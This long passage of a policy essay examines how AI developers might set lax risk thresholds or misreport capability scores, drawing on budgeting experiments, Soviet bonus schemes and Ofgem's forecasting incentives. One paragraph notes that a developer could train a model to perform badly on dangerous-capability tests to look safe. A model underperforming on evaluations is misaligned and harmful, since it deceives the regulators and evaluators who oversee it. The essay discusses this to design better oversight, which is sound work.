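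Still, a developer has reason to hold back only if it expects its framework to influence the rule and expects the rule to hurt it. A regulator that drew on a dozen frameworks would give each one little weight. A legal minimum also binds competitors, so a company that can meet a strict threshold more cheaply than its rivals may gain from publishing one and seeing it become law. The ratchet should be strongest for a developer whose framework others copy and who doubts that it can keep meeting its own threshold.

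Evidence from ordinary workplaces is mixed. At CCU, the largest drinks company in Chile, some supervisors raised sales goals sharply after good months, a practice called ratcheting, and others didn't. In 2016, a reorganization gave everyone the same published formula for setting goals. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) compares salespeople before and after the change. Reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by an average of 19%. But the formula still based future goals on past sales, and salespeople still slowed down as they succeeded. Those who had passed 120% of their monthly goal sold 27% less per day than those who were below 80%.

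Senior managers seem to respond differently. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) used nine annual surveys and found that companies raised managers' targets after a good year. But the managers then found their new targets easier, the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts. This pattern was clearer where long-term commitments were more credible. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran laboratory experiments and found substantial ratchet effects that nearly disappeared with labor market competition.

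An AI developer's position is closer to that of the Chilean salespeople, because it can't easily switch regulators and no legislature can credibly promise to leave the threshold alone. These studies measured how hard people worked, though, and a developer can avoid a stricter rule by publishing a laxer threshold instead of building worse models. Publishing a laxer threshold costs less than giving up sales.

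### One number for planning and for reward

Accountants have a broader version of this complaint. Companies use budgets for several purposes at once, and by the 1920s these included authorization, planning and control, according to *Budgeting Practice and Organisational Structure*. M. Edgar Barrett and LeRoy Fraser argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1977 that the purposes conflict. A company wants the most likely figure when it plans its cash needs, but one that is hard to reach when it is trying to motivate a manager. If it also judges the manager against the figure, the manager will want an easy one.

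Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, blamed the link between budgets and pay. Suppose a sales manager gets a bonus for selling 100 units. When the company sets the budget, she has a reason to claim that she can sell at most 90. If she has sold 99 by December, she has a reason to rush through a sale that would have gone better in January. Jensen's remedy was to remove targets from pay and reward each unit equally, with no jump at any number. He acknowledged that evidence on the cost of the existing system was "not extensive", although he believed that fixing it could sometimes raise productivity by 50 to 100%.

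Most AI thresholds have the kind of jump in consequences that Jensen wanted to remove. If a score of 50% triggers safeguards costing $100 million, a developer that scores 51% can save the whole amount by reporting 49%. If the cost of safeguards instead rose by $2 million for each percentage point, the same misreport would save $4 million. But Jensen could assume that a company knows how many units its manager has sold, whereas an AI developer usually runs its own tests. Even a gradual schedule therefore rewards the developer for scoring low, and lowering its score by 30 points would still save $60 million.

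Regulators also want to use one threshold both to learn when dangerous abilities are approaching, so that hospitals or software companies can prepare, and to force the developer to act. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), written for a possible government-led effort to build very powerful AI, recommends a "significant buffer" between the abilities that developers must report and those that trigger a pause. A developer might have to report at 20% and pause at 60%. Reporting would then have few immediate consequences, so even a modest chance of being caught hiding a result should be enough to persuade developers to report. They would still have some reason not to, because the regulator would learn from the first report which model to watch, making it harder to hide that the model had later crossed the pause threshold. A regulator could also keep a single number and pay developers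 for its accuracy, as some schemes in planned economies and utility regulation have done.

### Sincere but convenient judgments

The inequality assumes that the developer knows whether its model has crossed the threshold, but often it doesn't. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and developers release more powerful models before such studies finish.

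A high trigger cost can bias a report without anyone lying. Suppose staff could reasonably estimate the chance of crossing the threshold at anywhere from 30% to 70%. With $100 million at stake, managers may ask for another study whenever an estimate is near 70%, but accept the first one near 30%. Each of them may sincerely believe the result. Their report is honest by the definition used here, but the regulator learns less from it than it could from the company's evidence.

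This probably describes most distortion better than deliberate concealment does, and it affects which remedies will work. Larger fines won't do much, because a reading within the range of expert opinion will usually fall under the state laws' good-faith exemption. Lowering the cost of crossing a threshold still helps because it removes the reason to prefer one reading. Another remedy is to reverse the default, so that safeguards apply unless the developer can rule out a crossing. Anthropic says it has done this when it was unsure. It also says it could provide the safeguards at reasonable cost, so its behavior doesn't show whether it would be as cautious if the cost were ruinous.

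### Honest reports with no action behind them

Removing the consequences of crossing a threshold would remove the incentive to conceal a crossing, but it would also remove the safeguards. GovAI raises this concern about Anthropic's new policy, which replaced the pause commitment with published risk reports. It thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A report that admitted to such a risk while defending the release wouldn't provoke the same reaction as a pause. GovAI still prefers honesty about the company's limits to a commitment the company wouldn't have kept. If GovAI is right that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, the change removed less protection than it appears to.

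Kaplow and Shavell show that an authority can sometimes get honest reports without weakening deterrence. It sets the sanction for confessing equal to the average sanction for keeping quiet. People then commit as many harmful acts as before, but they confess to them, which saves the authority the cost of investigating. By the same reasoning, a regulator can demand only so much of a developer that declares it has crossed a threshold. If F + R is $51 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, the regulator can require a response costing about $10 million before concealment becomes cheaper. To require a $100 million response at the same chance of discovery, it would have to raise F + R to about $500 million.

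A government could also act on a developer's declaration that it has crossed a threshold while keeping the burden on that developer small, for instance by requiring safeguards from every company at once. Anthropic originally hoped its thresholds would work this way and that its evidence of a crossing would persuade governments and other developers to respond. It now says this mostly didn't happen, partly because the evidence was ambiguous and partly because governments moved slowly.

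## Schemes that reward accurate forecasts, from Soviet planning to British utilities

Jensen proposed to stop dishonest budgeting by no longer tying pay to targets. Soviet planners couldn't do that, because they needed to know in advance what each factory would deliver to the others. In 1971 they began introducing a bonus system that let an enterprise choose its own target and paid it most for choosing the one it expected to reach. Weitzman worked out the mathematics in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

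The Soviet bonus was a truth-inducing scheme, a payment or penalty rule under which a party does best by stating what it truly expects. Such schemes challenge premise 5, that a party that gains from laxity will choose it. The party still writes its own target, but someone else sets the payments so that a lax target earns it less.

### How the Soviet bonus worked

Planners first gave the enterprise a provisional target, a base bonus for meeting it, and three rates, a, b and c. The enterprise then declared its own target, which could be higher or lower. At the end of the period it received

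bonus = base + b × (declared target − provisional target) + a × overshoot − c × shortfall

The enterprise measured its overshoot or shortfall against the target it had declared. The scheme works only if 0 < a < b < c.

Suppose a is 1, b is 2 and c is 3. The provisional target is 50 units, and the enterprise knows it will make 70.

| Declared target | Earned by declaring | Overshoot or shortfall | Total above base |
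|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | +20 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | +10 | 30 |
| 70 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 80 | 60 | −30 | 30 |
| 90 | 80 | −60 | 20 |

Declaring 70 earns the most. A promised unit earns 2 but an unpromised one earns only 1, so the enterprise loses 1 for every unit it hides. If it promises a unit that it can't deliver, it earns 2 and then pays 3, so it again loses 1.

The planners don't need to know what the enterprise can do. If they had set the provisional target at 40, every total in the table would be 20 higher, and 70 would still be the best declaration. But they must fix the provisional target before the enterprise declares, without letting the enterprise influence it.

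The same formula can also be written as

bonus = base + b × (actual output − provisional target) − (b − a) × overshoot − (c − b) × shortfall

The first two terms pay for output, whatever the enterprise declared. The last two are fines for a wrong forecast.

Enterprises rarely know their output exactly, so they have to choose a declaration from a range of possible results. Raising the declaration by one unit gains b − a if the enterprise still meets its target and loses c − b if it falls short. It should keep raising the declaration until the expected gain and loss are equal. If q is the chance of falling short, that happens when

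(b − a)(1 − q) = (c − b)q, which gives q = (b − a)/(c − a)

With rates of 1, 2 and 3, q is one half, so the enterprise declares the median, the level it is as likely to miss as to reach. If c rises to 5, q falls to one quarter. An enterprise that thought every result between 60 and 80 equally likely would declare 70 under the first rates and 65 under the second. Both declarations are honest, but planners have to remember which rates produced them.

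Weitzman suggested basing rate b on the value of a unit promised in advance, rate a on the value of an unexpected unit, and rate c on the damage from an unexpected shortage. The Soviet guidelines said only that a should be at least 30% below b, and c at least 30% above b. Weitzman saw no sign that planners had analyzed the rates any further.

The result also depends on how managers feel about risk. A manager who dislikes losing money more than he enjoys gaining it will declare less than the formula predicts. But effort makes declarations more dependable, because a manager who expects a shortfall may work harder to avoid it.

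Weitzman left the ratchet effect out of his calculations. He expected the new system to weaken it but not remove it, since planners were supposed to fix the rates for five years at a time. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, a comment on Weitzman's paper, Snowberger (1977) began to analyze what happens when planners adjust later targets to past performance. Grigoriadis writes in lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice for this reason, but his summary gives little idea of how large the effect was. Weitzman had heard only sporadic reports, including that some enterprises had trouble understanding the system.

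### Truth-inducing pay in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the idea more cleanly because they control what everyone knows. They usually compare truth-inducing pay with "slack-inducing" pay, which rewards people for beating a target they chose themselves. In a typical slack-inducing scheme, Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, paid workers $1.35 per round plus five cents for each unit above the target. A worker who makes 15 units under this rule earns $1.35 by truthfully setting a target of 15, and $2.10 by setting it at zero.

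In *Participative Budgeting* (1988), Chow, Cooper and Waller had participants play subordinates who helped set their own budgets and then did a simple production task. The four conditions varied whether pay was truth-inducing or slack-inducing, and whether the subordinate knew more than the superior about what the subordinate could produce. When both had the same information, slack did not differ significantly between the two kinds of pay. When the subordinate knew more, which is the condition that resembles AI oversight, slack was significantly lower under truth-inducing pay.

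Attitudes to risk also mattered, as Weitzman's model predicts. In a separate 1988 experiment by Waller, summarized by Stevens, switching to truth-inducing pay significantly reduced slack only among risk-neutral participants. An AI company whose managers fear a large public miss may therefore give a cautious figure even under a well-designed rule.

Over several rounds, Chow, Cooper and Haddad (1991) compared truth-inducing pay with a simpler rule that barred participants from setting a budget below a floor based on their own past performance. According to Stevens, the floor reduced slack as effectively as truth-inducing pay did, which favors imposed limits. But the floor requires a record of past performance, and a developer approaching a new kind of dangerous ability has none. The experiments that Stevens reviews also lasted three rounds at most, so participants had little time to learn to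 hold back their performance to keep the floor low.

Participants built less slack into their budgets than economic theory would suggest, which left less for truth-inducing pay to remove. Waller's participants set their budgets at an average of 80% of what they expected to produce, an honesty share of about 80%, even under a rule that paid them most for a budget of zero. Stevens writes that both experiments by Chow and his co-authors had similar results. He suspects that social pressure helped limit slack, because participants in the 1991 experiment counted each other's output and those in the 1988 experiment knew that the experimenters would eventually see their slack.

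Libby (2003), in *The Effect of Fairness in Contracting on the Creation of Budgetary Slack*, varied how fairly participants were treated when their contracts were drawn up. A fair process significantly reduced slack under slack-inducing pay, but under truth-inducing pay slack was low whether or not the process was fair. A regulator with a good payment rule may therefore not need the goodwill that supporters of self-set thresholds hope to gain from companies.

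### Ofgem's menu of contracts

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, tried a truth-inducing scheme on companies with far more at stake. It sets the revenue that the private monopolies running Great Britain's gas and electricity networks can collect for several years at a time. Each company forecasts its total spending, Ofgem sets an allowance, and the company keeps part of whatever it saves. Since the company knows its costs better than Ofgem does, it has a reason to overstate its spending in the forecast.

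In RIIO-1, the set of controls that began in 2013, Ofgem used an Information Quality Incentive to counter this. It compared each company's forecast with its own estimate of the company's costs, and the ratio between them determined three things:

- the allowance, which was 75% Ofgem's estimate and 25% the company's forecast;
- the share of any underspending that the company kept, and of any overspending that it bore;
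- an upfront payment or penalty.

A company that submitted a forecast was in effect choosing a contract from a menu. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) reproduces the menu for electricity and gas transmission companies. The figures below come from that menu and are in millions of pounds, for a company whose costs Ofgem estimates at £100 million.

| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
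|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance | 100.00 | 102.50 | 105.00 | 107.50 |
| Company's share | 50% | 48% | 45% | 43% |
| Upfront payment | 2.50 | 1.19 | −0.25 | −1.81 |
| Total reward if it spends 100 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Total reward if it spends 110 | −2.38 when accurate | see below | | |

| The same, for each forecast | −2.50 | −2.38 | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| Total reward if it spends 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | −7.00 | −7.13 |
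| Total reward if it spends 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | −11.38 |

For any level of spending, the company does best if its forecast was accurate. A company that expects to spend little wants the 50% share because it expects to have savings to keep. One that expects to spend a lot accepts a worse upfront payment so that it bears a smaller share of the overspending. Within each column, the reward changes linearly with spending, so a company that cares about its average reward should forecast its average expected cost. The Soviet bonus would have encouraged forecasts of the median or some other point in the range.

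The British penalties for a wrong forecast were much lighter than the Soviet ones. A company that spends £100 million loses £0.12 million by forecasting £110 million, £0.50 million by forecasting £120 million and £1.12 million by forecasting £130 million. The loss grows with the square of the error, so a little padding costs almost nothing. In Ofgem's gas distribution example, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million earned only £0.3 million less than if it had forecast correctly.

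### Padding or efficiency

By 2018, Ofgem could compare the forecasts with what companies expected to spend by the end of RIIO-1, according to their submissions for 2016/17, partway through the controls. By that measure, forecasts were 22% too high in gas distribution, 20% in electricity transmission, 10% in electricity distribution and 3% in gas transmission.

Ofgem had also "fast-tracked" some companies, settling early with those whose plans it judged good enough. In electricity distribution, the fast-tracked companies' forecasts were 1% too high, compared with 14% for the rest. In electricity transmission, the figures were 14% and 23%. The prospect of an early settlement may have made companies more candid, but Ofgem chose companies with good plans, so their forecasts may have been more accurate anyway.

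The gap could have causes other than padding. Ofgem acknowledged that some of it could reflect greater efficiency and better service. RIIO-1 rewarded companies for cutting costs after their allowances were set, and a company could have forecast its costs honestly and then found a cheaper way to replace pipes in 2015. Prices may also have turned out lower than everyone expected, which would have made many honest forecasts too high. Ofgem later decided to index some costs, such as construction and labor, to avoid having to forecast them.

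The evidence therefore shows that the incentive did not produce accurate forecasts. It doesn't show how much of the error was deliberate, and it can't show how large the errors would have been without the incentive. One network company told Ofgem that the scheme had led to better outcomes than having none. Companies' internal budgets from the time would help identify deliberate errors, since a company that was padding its forecasts should have planned to spend less than it told Ofgem.

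The trial was also a flawed test of the theory. Some respondents said the scheme could have worked better if Ofgem had shared its design earlier. A menu can hardly influence forecasts that companies write before they see it.

### Why Ofgem dropped the scheme

Ofgem was not persuaded that earlier publication would have solved the problem. In its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), Ofgem decided not to keep the incentive in its existing form for the gas and electricity transmission and gas distribution companies. It called the mechanism complex and often misunderstood. Its main objection was that the scheme needs the regulator's view of costs to be independent of the company's, and Ofgem didn't think its own view was independent enough in these sectors.

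Under the menu, a small increase in Ofgem's estimate can outweigh the penalty for an inaccurate forecast. Suppose a company that expects to spend £100 million forecasts £110 million, and Ofgem responds by raising its own estimate from £100 million to £101 million. The inaccurate forecast costs the company about £0.12 million, but the higher estimate is worth about £0.5 million to it. Padding the forecast by £10 million is profitable whenever it raises Ofgem's estimate by more than about £0.25 million. The Soviet scheme had the same weakness, because an enterprise that could talk planners into a lower provisional target would collect a larger bonus for the same output.

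Ofgem considered a tougher version, in which it would have published the menu in advance and varied the company's share from 80% for the lowest forecasts to 20% for the highest. In the gas distribution example, the misleading forecast would then have cost £2 million instead of £0.3 million. But larger penalties would not have made Ofgem's estimate independent.

Another option came from Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. Under its rule, a company that forecast 10% more than Ofwat's estimate would keep 40% of any savings and bear 60% of any overspending. A company that forecast 10% less would keep 60% of savings and bear 50% of overspending. Under these terms, a low forecast never leaves the company worse off, whatever it expects to spend, unless Ofwat uses the forecast to cut the company's allowance. Ofgem accordingly described Ofwat's scheme as aiming for ambitious forecasts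 and its own as aiming for accurate ones. AI regulators face the same choice between ambition and accuracy, because rewarding strict thresholds would lead developers to set strict thresholds they don't believe in.

For RIIO-2, which began in 2021, Ofgem replaced the menu with two mechanisms. One sets the share of savings a company keeps, based on how confidently Ofgem can estimate the company's costs independently. Ofgem's working assumption was that this share would be 50% for costs it could estimate with high confidence and 15% for the others. A company with 60% of its costs in the first group would keep 36% of its savings. Companies could move costs into that group by supplying independent evidence, such as the results of competitive bidding.

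The other mechanism, the Business Plan Incentive, has four stages, and Ofgem capped the net reward or penalty at 2% of the company's allowed spending:

1. A plan that lacks the minimum information costs the company 0.5% of its allowed spending.
2. A company can earn a reward for showing that its plan offers consumers additional value.
3. When Ofgem removes poorly justified costs from the low-confidence group, it fines the company 10% of the amount removed.
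4. A company earns a reward if it forecasts less than Ofgem's benchmark for high-confidence costs and Ofgem can use the information.

The fourth stage comes closest to paying for private information. Without it, a company that expected its costs to fall below the benchmark could say nothing and keep part of the savings later. Ofgem offered the same share upfront, so a company that disclosed its lower forecast got the money sooner. Ofgem could then use what it learned to set other companies' allowances.

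The third stage relies on Ofgem detecting unnecessary costs. If the company above adds £10 million of them and Ofgem removes them, the company pays £1 million. If Ofgem misses them, the company keeps about £3.6 million. Leaving aside the cap and any small change in the company's share, padding pays unless Ofgem is more than 78% likely to catch it. The replacement therefore also depends on verification, although it requires Ofgem to judge particular costs instead of relying on one overall estimate.

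Ofgem has kept both a spending incentive and a business plan incentive for RIIO-3, which began in April 2026.

### What an AI regulator could score

An AI regulator could keep the Soviet bonus's fines for wrong forecasts but drop its payments for output, which would reward developers for a model's dangerous abilities. Before training a model, a developer would forecast what share of a set of dangerous tasks the model would complete. An outside evaluator would later test the model, and the developer would pay a fine for each percentage point of error. The regulator wouldn't need its own estimate, so it would avoid the problem that made Ofgem's menu fail.

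The regulator could also choose how cautious the forecast should be. Suppose the developer pays $3 million for each point by which the result exceeds the forecast, and $1 million for each point by which it falls short. The developer then minimizes its expected payment by forecasting a level that it thinks the model has a 25% chance of exceeding. That would suit a regulator that worries more about underestimates than overestimates.

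Other consequences of the forecast could outweigh these payments. Suppose a forecast of 60% obliges the developer to build safeguards costing $100 million, while a forecast of 40% does not. A developer that expects 60% would pay $60 million for forecasting 40%, but would still save $40 million if it never had to build the safeguards. The fine would have to exceed $5 million per point to make the lower forecast unprofitable. A regulator can keep the fines smaller by attaching few duties to the forecast and basing the expensive ones on the test result.

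The developer must not control the result either. Weitzman saw it as an advantage that managers would work to hit their declared targets. But a developer could make its forecast look accurate and its model look safe by training the model to perform badly on the test. An outside evaluator would need to keep the tasks secret and have enough access to detect such training.

Scoring developers on their forecasts of incident counts could encourage them to underreport. If a developer forecasts five security incidents and discovers nine, a fine for the error gives it a reason to report only five. Scoring makes sense for incidents that someone else can count, such as attacks that victims report. Even then, a developer that expects two incidents a quarter could easily see none or four by chance, so the regulator would need to average scores over a long period.

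These schemes may work better for forecasts of cost. Weitzman suggested using his for government contracts, where an agency wants to know early what, say, an experimental nuclear reactor will cost. AI developers likewise know more than regulators about the cost of safeguards, and have reason to exaggerate it when arguing against a rule. An auditor could later compare OpenAI's estimate of the computing power its new monitoring needs, for example, with metered use.

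The scheme fails for rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer privately puts the yearly chance of one at 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 10,000. The chance of no catastrophe in 100 years of operation is about 90% if the private figure is right and 99% if the reported one is, so a century without one would give the regulator very little evidence of whether the developer reported honestly.

Fines don't help much either. A standard rule for encouraging honest probability estimates sets the fine in proportion to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. With a maximum fine of $1 billion, the developer's false report would raise its expected fine by only $810 a year. Steeper rules exist, but under them the company would owe most of the money after a catastrophe, when it may be unable to pay.

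Regulators could instead score forecasts of intermediate steps, much as Koessler and her co-authors divide the path to harm among assessors. A developer might forecast how many novices would complete a harmless laboratory task with its model's help, or how long expert testers would need to get past its safeguards. Both results would be known within months. Accurate forecasts would improve estimates of the larger risk, though regulators would still not be scoring estimates of the chance that someone attempts an attack.

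Outcomes can't show which threshold is right, because that depends partly on how much risk the public should bear. If one developer proposes adding safeguards when its model completes 20% of the dangerous tasks and another proposes 50%, later test results will show only when their models reached those levels. A regulator could therefore set the threshold at 20% and pay developers for accurate forecasts of when their models will reach it.

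## What budgeting experiments show when people propose their own targets

An AI developer that sets its own risk threshold gains nothing extra by stating the figure it believes is right. It is in a similar position to a manager who proposes her own budget and keeps whatever she doesn't need. Accountants call it participative budgeting when managers help set their own budgets inside a firm. The practice is common. *The Influence of Peers on Managerial Honesty in Participative Budgeting* (Plähn, 2024) cites a Deloitte survey in which 72% of organizations used a bottom-up approach to prepare their annual budgets.

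According to Premise 5, a party that gains from laxity will choose it. If that is right, managers who propose their own budgets will ask for as much as the rules allow. Experimenters have been testing this prediction since the 1980s.

### The standard experiment

Many of these experiments follow a design from Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001), in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*. Krishnan, Marinich and Shields (2013), in *Participative Budgeting, Psychological Contracts, and Honesty of Communication*, ran a version with 82 MBA students, who earned about $17 each for 50 minutes' work. Every student played a manager, and each period had four steps:

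1. The manager privately learns what production will cost. Any amount from $2 to $8 is equally likely, and her superior knows only that range.
2. She requests a budget.
3. The superior approves a budget. (The superior was really a preset rule, which the students didn't know.)
4. If the budget covers the cost, production goes ahead and she keeps the difference. The superior never finds out the true cost.

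Some superiors approved every request, an arrangement called a trust contract. Under a trust contract, a manager can ask for $8 every time at no risk, which earns her an average of $3 of slack per period. A manager who cared only about money would do that, and her honesty share, the part of the available slack she leaves unclaimed, would be 0%. The average honesty share over the first five periods was 77%. Individual scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

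Evans and his co-authors had already found that participants gave up money to report honestly or partly honestly, and that they didn't lie more as lying became more profitable. In a 1985 experiment, S. Mark Young asked participants how much they could produce instead of what it would cost. His participants also built in less than the maximum slack, and those with private information about their abilities did not build in significantly more slack than those without it.

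Other groups have been much less honest. In *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) paired 174 undergraduates into 87 teams of a manager and an assistant. Costs ranged from 4,000 to 6,000 units of an experimental currency, and headquarters funded any request within that range. When the manager kept all the slack, the average honesty share was 19%. Managers padded their requests by an average of 975 units, worth about $8 if a die roll picked that period for payment.

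Both experiments used nearly the same contract, so something else must explain the gap between 77% and 19%. The participants in one were MBA students with an average of almost four years' work experience, while those in the other were undergraduates with more money at stake in each paid decision. Neither experiment isolated the effects of these differences. The results therefore provide very little basis for predicting how honest a new group will be, let alone a group of AI companies.

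### How much honesty a superior needs

Krishnan and her co-authors also tested two other kinds of superior. One cut every request by a random amount of about $1. The other ignored requests and always granted $5. To compare the firm's results, they assumed the firm sold the product for $8.

| | Approves every request | Cuts every request by about $1 | Always grants $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average honesty share | 77% | 54% | 65% |
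| Expected profit per period if managers care only about money | $0 | $0.83 | $1.50 |
| Actual profit per period | $2.21 | $1.05 | $1.49 |

The first and last columns correspond roughly to self-set and imposed targets. The superior who trusted the managers made about 50% more than the one who imposed a target, even though those managers took almost a quarter of the available slack.

That result depends on how honest the managers are. Under a trust contract, a perfectly honest manager would leave the firm $3 per period, so the firm's profit is about $3 multiplied by the honesty share. If the superior always grants $5, the firm earns $1.50 whatever managers say, because production goes ahead half the time and yields $3 when it does. A fixed budget of $4 or $6 would earn $1.33, so $5 is the best figure to impose. The superior gains from letting managers propose their own budgets if the honesty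 share is above 50%. At the 19% that Church and his co-authors found, a trusting superior would make only $0.57 and should impose a budget instead.

So experiments with nearly identical contracts fall on opposite sides of the break-even share of honest people. A regulator choosing between self-set and imposed thresholds must make the same calculation without knowing what share of people are honest. A lax threshold may also do much more harm than a padded budget, which would raise the break-even share above 50%.

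An imposed budget removed the profit from lying but didn't make managers fully truthful. Managers whose superior always granted $5 still inflated their requests by about a third of the available slack, although this couldn't increase their budgets. Their honesty share was still 63% in the fourth and fifth periods, when it should have risen with experience if they had simply been slow to notice that inflating their requests didn't help.

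### Asking for proposals and then discounting them

The superior who cut every request received the least honest reports of the three. Krishnan and colleagues explain this by the psychological contract, meaning what an employee believes the other side has promised. Someone asked for a proposal expects it to count. Managers rated how well their superior had kept promises, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 6.1 among managers with the trusting superior, 3.6 among those whose requests were cut, and 3.4 among those whose requests were ignored. On this account, managers pad their budgets partly to get even, and they can still profit from doing so when their requests are cut.

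Self-defense may explain much of the padding instead. Suppose a manager has a cost of $5 and wants no slack. Her superior will cut her request by up to $1.20, so she has to ask for $6.20 to be sure of covering her cost. Under the standard formula, she would then score as 60% honest, close to the 54% that the experimenters recorded. AI regulators could teach developers to pad in the same way if they invited them to propose thresholds and then routinely tightened every proposal.

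The damage seemed to last. After five periods, the experimenters told the students that a personnel change had given them a new superior. Managers who moved to a trusting superior after one of the other two had an honesty share of 63%, compared with 76% for those who started with one. They also rated the new superior as less honest, although this superior had approved all their requests. The experiment had no group that kept a trust contract for all ten periods, so some of the drop could come from familiarity with the game, but this is less likely because honesty didn't fall significantly within the first five periods.

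Plähn's review includes two other experiments on the choice of rule. Brown and co-authors found in 2016 that managers reported less honestly and thought more strategically about what to say when the superior set the budget than when the managers set it themselves. This is some of the most direct evidence for self-set targets in the budgeting literature. In 2022, Douthit and co-authors compared superiors who chose a contract with superiors who were assigned one. Managers were more honest when the superior had chosen, whether the contract was a trust contract or one that allowed the superior to reject budgets. Managers said they felt trusted when the superior chose the trust contract, and they took the choice of the stricter contract as a sign that the superior meant to enforce good behavior.

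Switching from trust to control can also discourage honesty, however. In *Think Twice before Going for Incentives* (Cardinaels and Yin, 2015), superiors saw how managers had reported under a trust contract and could then replace it with one that rewarded truthful reports. The rewards encouraged honesty, but the decision to introduce them also led managers to conclude that their colleagues had been lying, which made them less honest. A government that replaces self-set thresholds with its own could similarly lead developers to conclude that their competitors have been reporting dishonestly.

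### The power to refuse

A trust contract is an extreme case, since most superiors can reject a budget. Schatzberg and Stevens (2008) examined this power in *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization*, an experiment with 96 MBA students. In each pair, a producer proposed an output target to a manager and then privately chose how hard to work.

The producer earned 60 cents plus 5 cents for each unit above the target, so a target of zero paid the most. Working hard raised expected output from 6 units to 8, which added 10 cents to the producer's expected pay but cost the producer 15 cents more than low effort. A selfish producer would therefore propose zero and put in low effort. The manager could see the low target but not the low effort, because either level of effort could produce a good or a bad result.

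Giving managers the power to reject the target cut slack by about half. Some slack remained, partly because managers chose to allow it. Those who allowed more slack expected more effort in return, and on average they got it, especially when the same manager and producer stayed paired for many rounds. This exchange raised the managers' expected pay without lowering the producers'.

The level of a developer's threshold is likewise public, but the care that goes into testing is mostly hidden from the regulator. If developers behave like these producers, a regulator that contests every point of the threshold could end up with worse tests. A strict threshold is of little use if the developer barely checks whether it has been crossed. The comparison is loose because the producers were returning a favor to one person, and companies may not respond to a regulator's leniency in the same way.

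The conditions also favored the veto. The students played both roles over at least 40 rounds, so managers knew what output to expect and could recognize a padded target. A regulator that can't tell which developers' thresholds are lax will either approve them all or reject some honest ones. It needs independent tests or other developers' results to make its veto credible.

### Stating a fact or making an offer

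People seem to find it harder to misstate a fact than to ask for a generous deal. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, compared two ways of making the same request. Some managers had to state what the project would cost, while others proposed how to divide the profit without mentioning a cost. Those who had to state a cost built in less slack, but only when the superior had no power to refuse the request.

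One explanation is that a veto turns the report into a negotiation, in which managers think about what share the superior will accept. Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The robustness of honesty effects on budget proposals*, tested this by hiding the superior's pay so that managers could not easily compare shares. Having to state a fact then strongly reduced slack, even when the superior had a veto. It still had an effect in a second experiment in which the superior also set the manager's salary.

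Rewording a budget request does not always work. In a 2016 experiment, Brown and co-authors asked some managers for a factual budget, others for the budget they preferred and others for a fair one, and found no significant difference between the three groups.

For AI thresholds, the distinction also affects what a government can enforce. "We propose a threshold of 50%" is an offer, whereas "Our evidence shows no need for extra safeguards below 50%" is a factual claim, and a developer whose staff had concluded otherwise would be lying. The state laws described earlier ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but they don't require developers to say what level their evidence supports. If they did, the ban would apply to that statement, and the requirement might also discourage some padding by people who dislike telling an outright lie.

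### Wanting to look honest

Managers may care more about appearing honest than about being honest. Hannan, Rankin and Towry (2006), in *The effect of information systems on honesty in managerial reporting*, proposed that managers weigh the benefit of appearing honest against the money they could make by misreporting. They varied how precisely a superior could estimate likely costs from an information system. Managers were more honest with a system than without one, but less honest with a precise system than with a rough one. When the superior has only a rough idea of costs, a manager can look honest while keeping some slack in the budget. With more precise information, looking honest means giving up nearly all of that slack, and some managers decide it isn't worth the lost money.

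According to Plähn, Abdel-Rahim and Stevens re-examined the question in 2018 and found that honesty instead rose as the system became more precise and accurate. The effect of partial information is therefore unsettled. Both experiments varied the quality of a superior's estimate, which is different from the ability to prove that a particular report is false.

Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens (2019), in *How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward?*, separated looking good from being good. An investor handed money to a manager, who privately observed the production costs, took some pay for himself and returned the rest. The managers reported in one of three ways:

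- a single figure for the amount returned;
- an accurate breakdown of costs and pay;
- a breakdown in which the manager decided what to call a cost and what to call pay.

Managers returned more money with the accurate breakdown than with the single figure. When they could label the items themselves, they relabeled some of their pay as production costs and returned no more than with the single figure. On average, the managers did not consider the relabeling dishonest, but the investors did, and they underestimated how much of it there was.

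In a second experiment, managers could choose between the single figure and the breakdown they labeled themselves. About 70% chose the breakdown, and much of what they reported in it was false. They could have avoided lying by giving the single figure, which suggests that they wanted credit for seeming open.

In the experiment, detail led managers to behave better only when they couldn't choose the labels, which is a reason to be cautious about detailed safety reports. A developer that publishes twenty pages of test results looks more forthcoming than one that publishes a sentence, but it may have decided for itself which failures to count as evidence of a dangerous ability and which to blame on a faulty test.

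### Colleagues who benefit and peers who watch

Church, Hannan and Kuang mainly studied what happens when someone else also gains from a lie. In half of their teams, the manager split the slack equally with the assistant. They adjusted the exchange rate so that managers earned the same amount from padding whether or not they shared the slack. Splitting the slack cut the average honesty share from 19% to 10%.

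Managers appear to have used the assistant as an excuse. When the slack was shared, nearly all said the assistant would want a padded budget. When the experimenters let another group choose between keeping 80% and keeping half, managers usually kept 80%, so they were not being especially generous. It made no difference whether the assistant could see the padding. But in a follow-up experiment, managers who learned that their assistant preferred truthful reporting were more honest than those who learned that the assistant wanted the money or who learned nothing.

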